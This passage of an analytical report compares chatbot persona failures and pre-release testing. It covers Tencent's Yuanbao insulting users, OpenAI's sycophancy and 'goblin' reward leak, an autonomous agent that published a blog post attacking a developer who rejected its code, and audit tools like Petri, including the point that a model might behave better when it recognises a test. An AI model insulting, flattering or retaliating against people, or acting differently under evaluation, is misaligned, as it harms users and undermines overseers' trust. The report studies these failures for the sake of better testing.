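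Tencent promised to improve the model. About six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image and tried several times to adjust it. The chatbot replaced the greeting with an obscenity about his mother. This time Tencent blamed abnormal outputs during multi-turn interactions, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). Microsoft gave nearly the same explanation in 2023, and it had the same weakness. In both Yuanbao cases the user had been asking for revisions, which may have mattered more than the number of turns. Tencent could have tested this by having simulated users repeatedly reject the chatbot's drafts.

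The next complaint about an OpenAI model's character was milder. Users of GPT-5.2 Instant, which came out in December 2025, found it preachy and overbearing, and it told people to take a breath when they were already calm. Entrepreneur (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions over the tone. OpenAI released a replacement on 3 March 2026 and conceded in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the earlier model could make unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or feelings.

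One example in the announcement only partly supports the claimed improvement. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the old model's reply began by assuring them that they weren't broken. OpenAI praises the new model for leaving this out. But the new reply also opens with the reassurance that there is usually nothing wrong with people who struggle to date there, and a later heading reads "You might not be the problem." The new wording is less effusive, but the model still seems to comfort people who haven't asked for it.

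Complaints like these don't always mean that a persona has failed. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people objected that it was colder, though it was also less sycophantic. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study which found that some users of AI companions respond to a personality update with grief. Users are good at noticing that a character has changed, but they sometimes resent changes that fix a problem.

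After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase caused little alarm until GPT-5.4, when both staff and users noticed many more such references.

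OpenAI then traced the habit to a persona called Nerdy, one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, which made goblins about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others. OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward signal. In 76.2 percent of the datasets its researchers examined, that signal tended to score answers that mentioned creatures higher than other answers to the same problem.

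OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions. Some of the model's own answers then went into later training data, which spread the pattern further. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered the training data.

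The taste for goblins was harmless, but the investigation is the best-documented example here of training one persona and accidentally changing another. If Microsoft rewarded lively replies in some situations, Bing Chat could similarly have become lively in situations where nobody wanted it, such as an argument about the date.

A 2026 case resembles Sydney but belongs in a different category. According to Mossdorf, in *WTF*, an AI agent with the persona "MJ Rathbun" offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the developer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Willison (2026) noted that the agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own agents, and seemed to act without supervision. Bing Chat could only threaten to expose people, but this agent made its attack public. However, someone outside the big companies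 had set up the agent and its character, so there was no developer launch at which testers could have caught the problem.

### How alike are the cases?

The table compares Bing Chat with the later failures of companies' own assistants. "Not described" means the company's public explanation does not cover the point.

| Case | What set it off | Testing beforehand | Who noticed | Time to a fix | Cause the company gave |
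|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Public preview of a new product | Red-teaming, simulated conversations, public trials | Users, at least one of them before the launch | 10 days to the cap on turns | Long conversations and copied tone |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Model update | Good test scores and a popular user trial; some testers uneasy | Some testers, then users | 4 days to the end of the rollback | Combined training changes, including a reward based on votes |
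| Grok, July 2025 | Software change | Not described | xAI and the public, in unclear order | 16 hours to the shutdown | Old instructions added by mistake |
| ChatGPT's goblins, from November 2025 | GPT-5.1 and its successors | Not described | Users and staff | About 4 months to retire the Nerdy personality | A reward that favoured creature metaphors |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | Release of the model | Not described | Users | About 3 months to a replacement | None |
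| Yuanbao, January 2026 | Requests to change code | Not described | The user it insulted | Unknown; another insult followed in February | A rare anomaly |

The cases are least alike in their causes. xAI blamed instructions and removed some of them. OpenAI blamed training signals, and although it changed the instructions first, it restored an older model the next day. Microsoft mostly changed instructions and never said whether it also needed to change the model. Neither case can therefore establish what went wrong with Sydney, and Grok is not proof that the metaprompt was to blame, since OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's failure to training.

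The evidence for the companies' explanations also varies in quality. For the goblins, OpenAI published rates with and without the persona and checked the reward signal directly. For GPT-4o, it gave a plausible explanation but no measurements, and the rollback undid all the changes at once, so it could not show which ones had caused the problem. xAI says it tested its explanation, and Tencent gave almost no explanation.

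Some of these failures were easier to find than others. Flattery, preachiness and mentions of goblins appeared in a great many conversations. Hostility from Yuanbao was apparently rare, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how common it was in Bing Chat. A company has a better excuse for missing a rare insult than for missing a tone that thousands of customers noticed in a weekend.

### New kinds of tests

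After the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. In a simple test of this kind, a model gets the same question twice, once from a user who believes the answer is yes and once from a user who believes it is no. The company also said it would let problems of personality, deception or reliability block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early as well.

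The second promise matters more, because the next failure may not be sycophancy. Seven months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Instant, whose tone annoyed people in a different way. It urged calm people to breathe, which the test with two users would miss because the model is not agreeing with anyone. OpenAI admitted that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks", but it has not said whether its testers noticed this one.

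Automated audits test a wider range of behavior. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one model examines another. A researcher writes an instruction in plain English, for example to correct the chatbot's mistake about a date and then refuse to back down. An auditor model plays the user over many turns. It can also write the system prompt, invent tool results, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A third model, the judge, reads the transcripts and scores them for sycophancy, deception and other faults. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic gave the auditor 111 such instructions and ran it on 14 models.

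Petri resembles Microsoft's automated tests of 2023, but its auditor is freer to react to what the chatbot writes, which matters for failures that build up over a conversation. The auditor can also invent search results, so it could show a chatbot a hostile news story about that chatbot. Nobody seems to have tried this with Bing Chat before the launch. However, someone still has to think of the situation and tell the judge what counts as bad. A model under test might also recognise the audit and behave better than it would with a customer.

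Real conversations avoid some of this, because users have already come up with the situations. A developer takes a stored conversation, removes names and other identifying details, cuts it off before one of the chatbot's replies and has the new model write that reply. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Instant on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and reported 22.5 percent fewer invented claims with web search and 9.6 percent fewer without it. That test measured accuracy, but the same method could use conversations in which users had complained of rudeness or flattery.

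Replaying old conversations with a new model would have weaknesses as a test of character. The earlier replies come from the old model, and a new model tends to continue in the same manner, so a replay may hide a change that would be obvious in a fresh conversation. The user's later messages also respond to the old model's replies, so the test is only reliable for one reply at a time. It also can't be used for a new product, which has no conversations to replay.

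Microsoft did have some conversations from the trials in India. It could have given the launch model Deepa Gupta's conversation from November 2022, up to the comparison with the robot Sofia, and read the model's reply.

### Were any failures caught before release?

The table includes only failures that became public, so it can't be used to estimate how often testers catch them before launch. News outlets usually don't report persona problems that a company fixes before launch, so the few examples that companies have published are more useful.

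The clearest example of a developer finding a persona failure before the public did is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing published with its release in May 2025. During training, the model sometimes repeated details from made-up scenarios that Anthropic had used in earlier research on deceptive AI, including a chicken producer called Jones Foods. Transcripts of that research were on the internet and had got into the training data. Anthropic trained the model further to stop this before the release. Gwern Branwen had made a similar prediction about Sydney, that the character would pass from published transcripts into a later model.

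The same report described the conversations in which two copies of the model drifted into thanking each other. Anthropic had also found this tendency before the public did, but it released the model with the tendency still there. Neither example shows that an audit tool like Petri, which Anthropic had not yet released, has stopped a bad persona from reaching the public.

GPT-4o's testers also partly caught a failure, but OpenAI overruled them. The outcome was better with GPT-5.5. Employees using the model noticed the goblins as soon as OpenAI began testing it in Codex, its tool for programmers. But they knew what to look for because users' complaints had started the investigation months before, so it is hard to credit testing alone with the catch.

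OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it added an instruction telling the model to avoid the creatures. Outsiders soon found the instruction, and Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, inferred from it that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI published its explanation the next day, along with a command that lets programmers remove the instruction.
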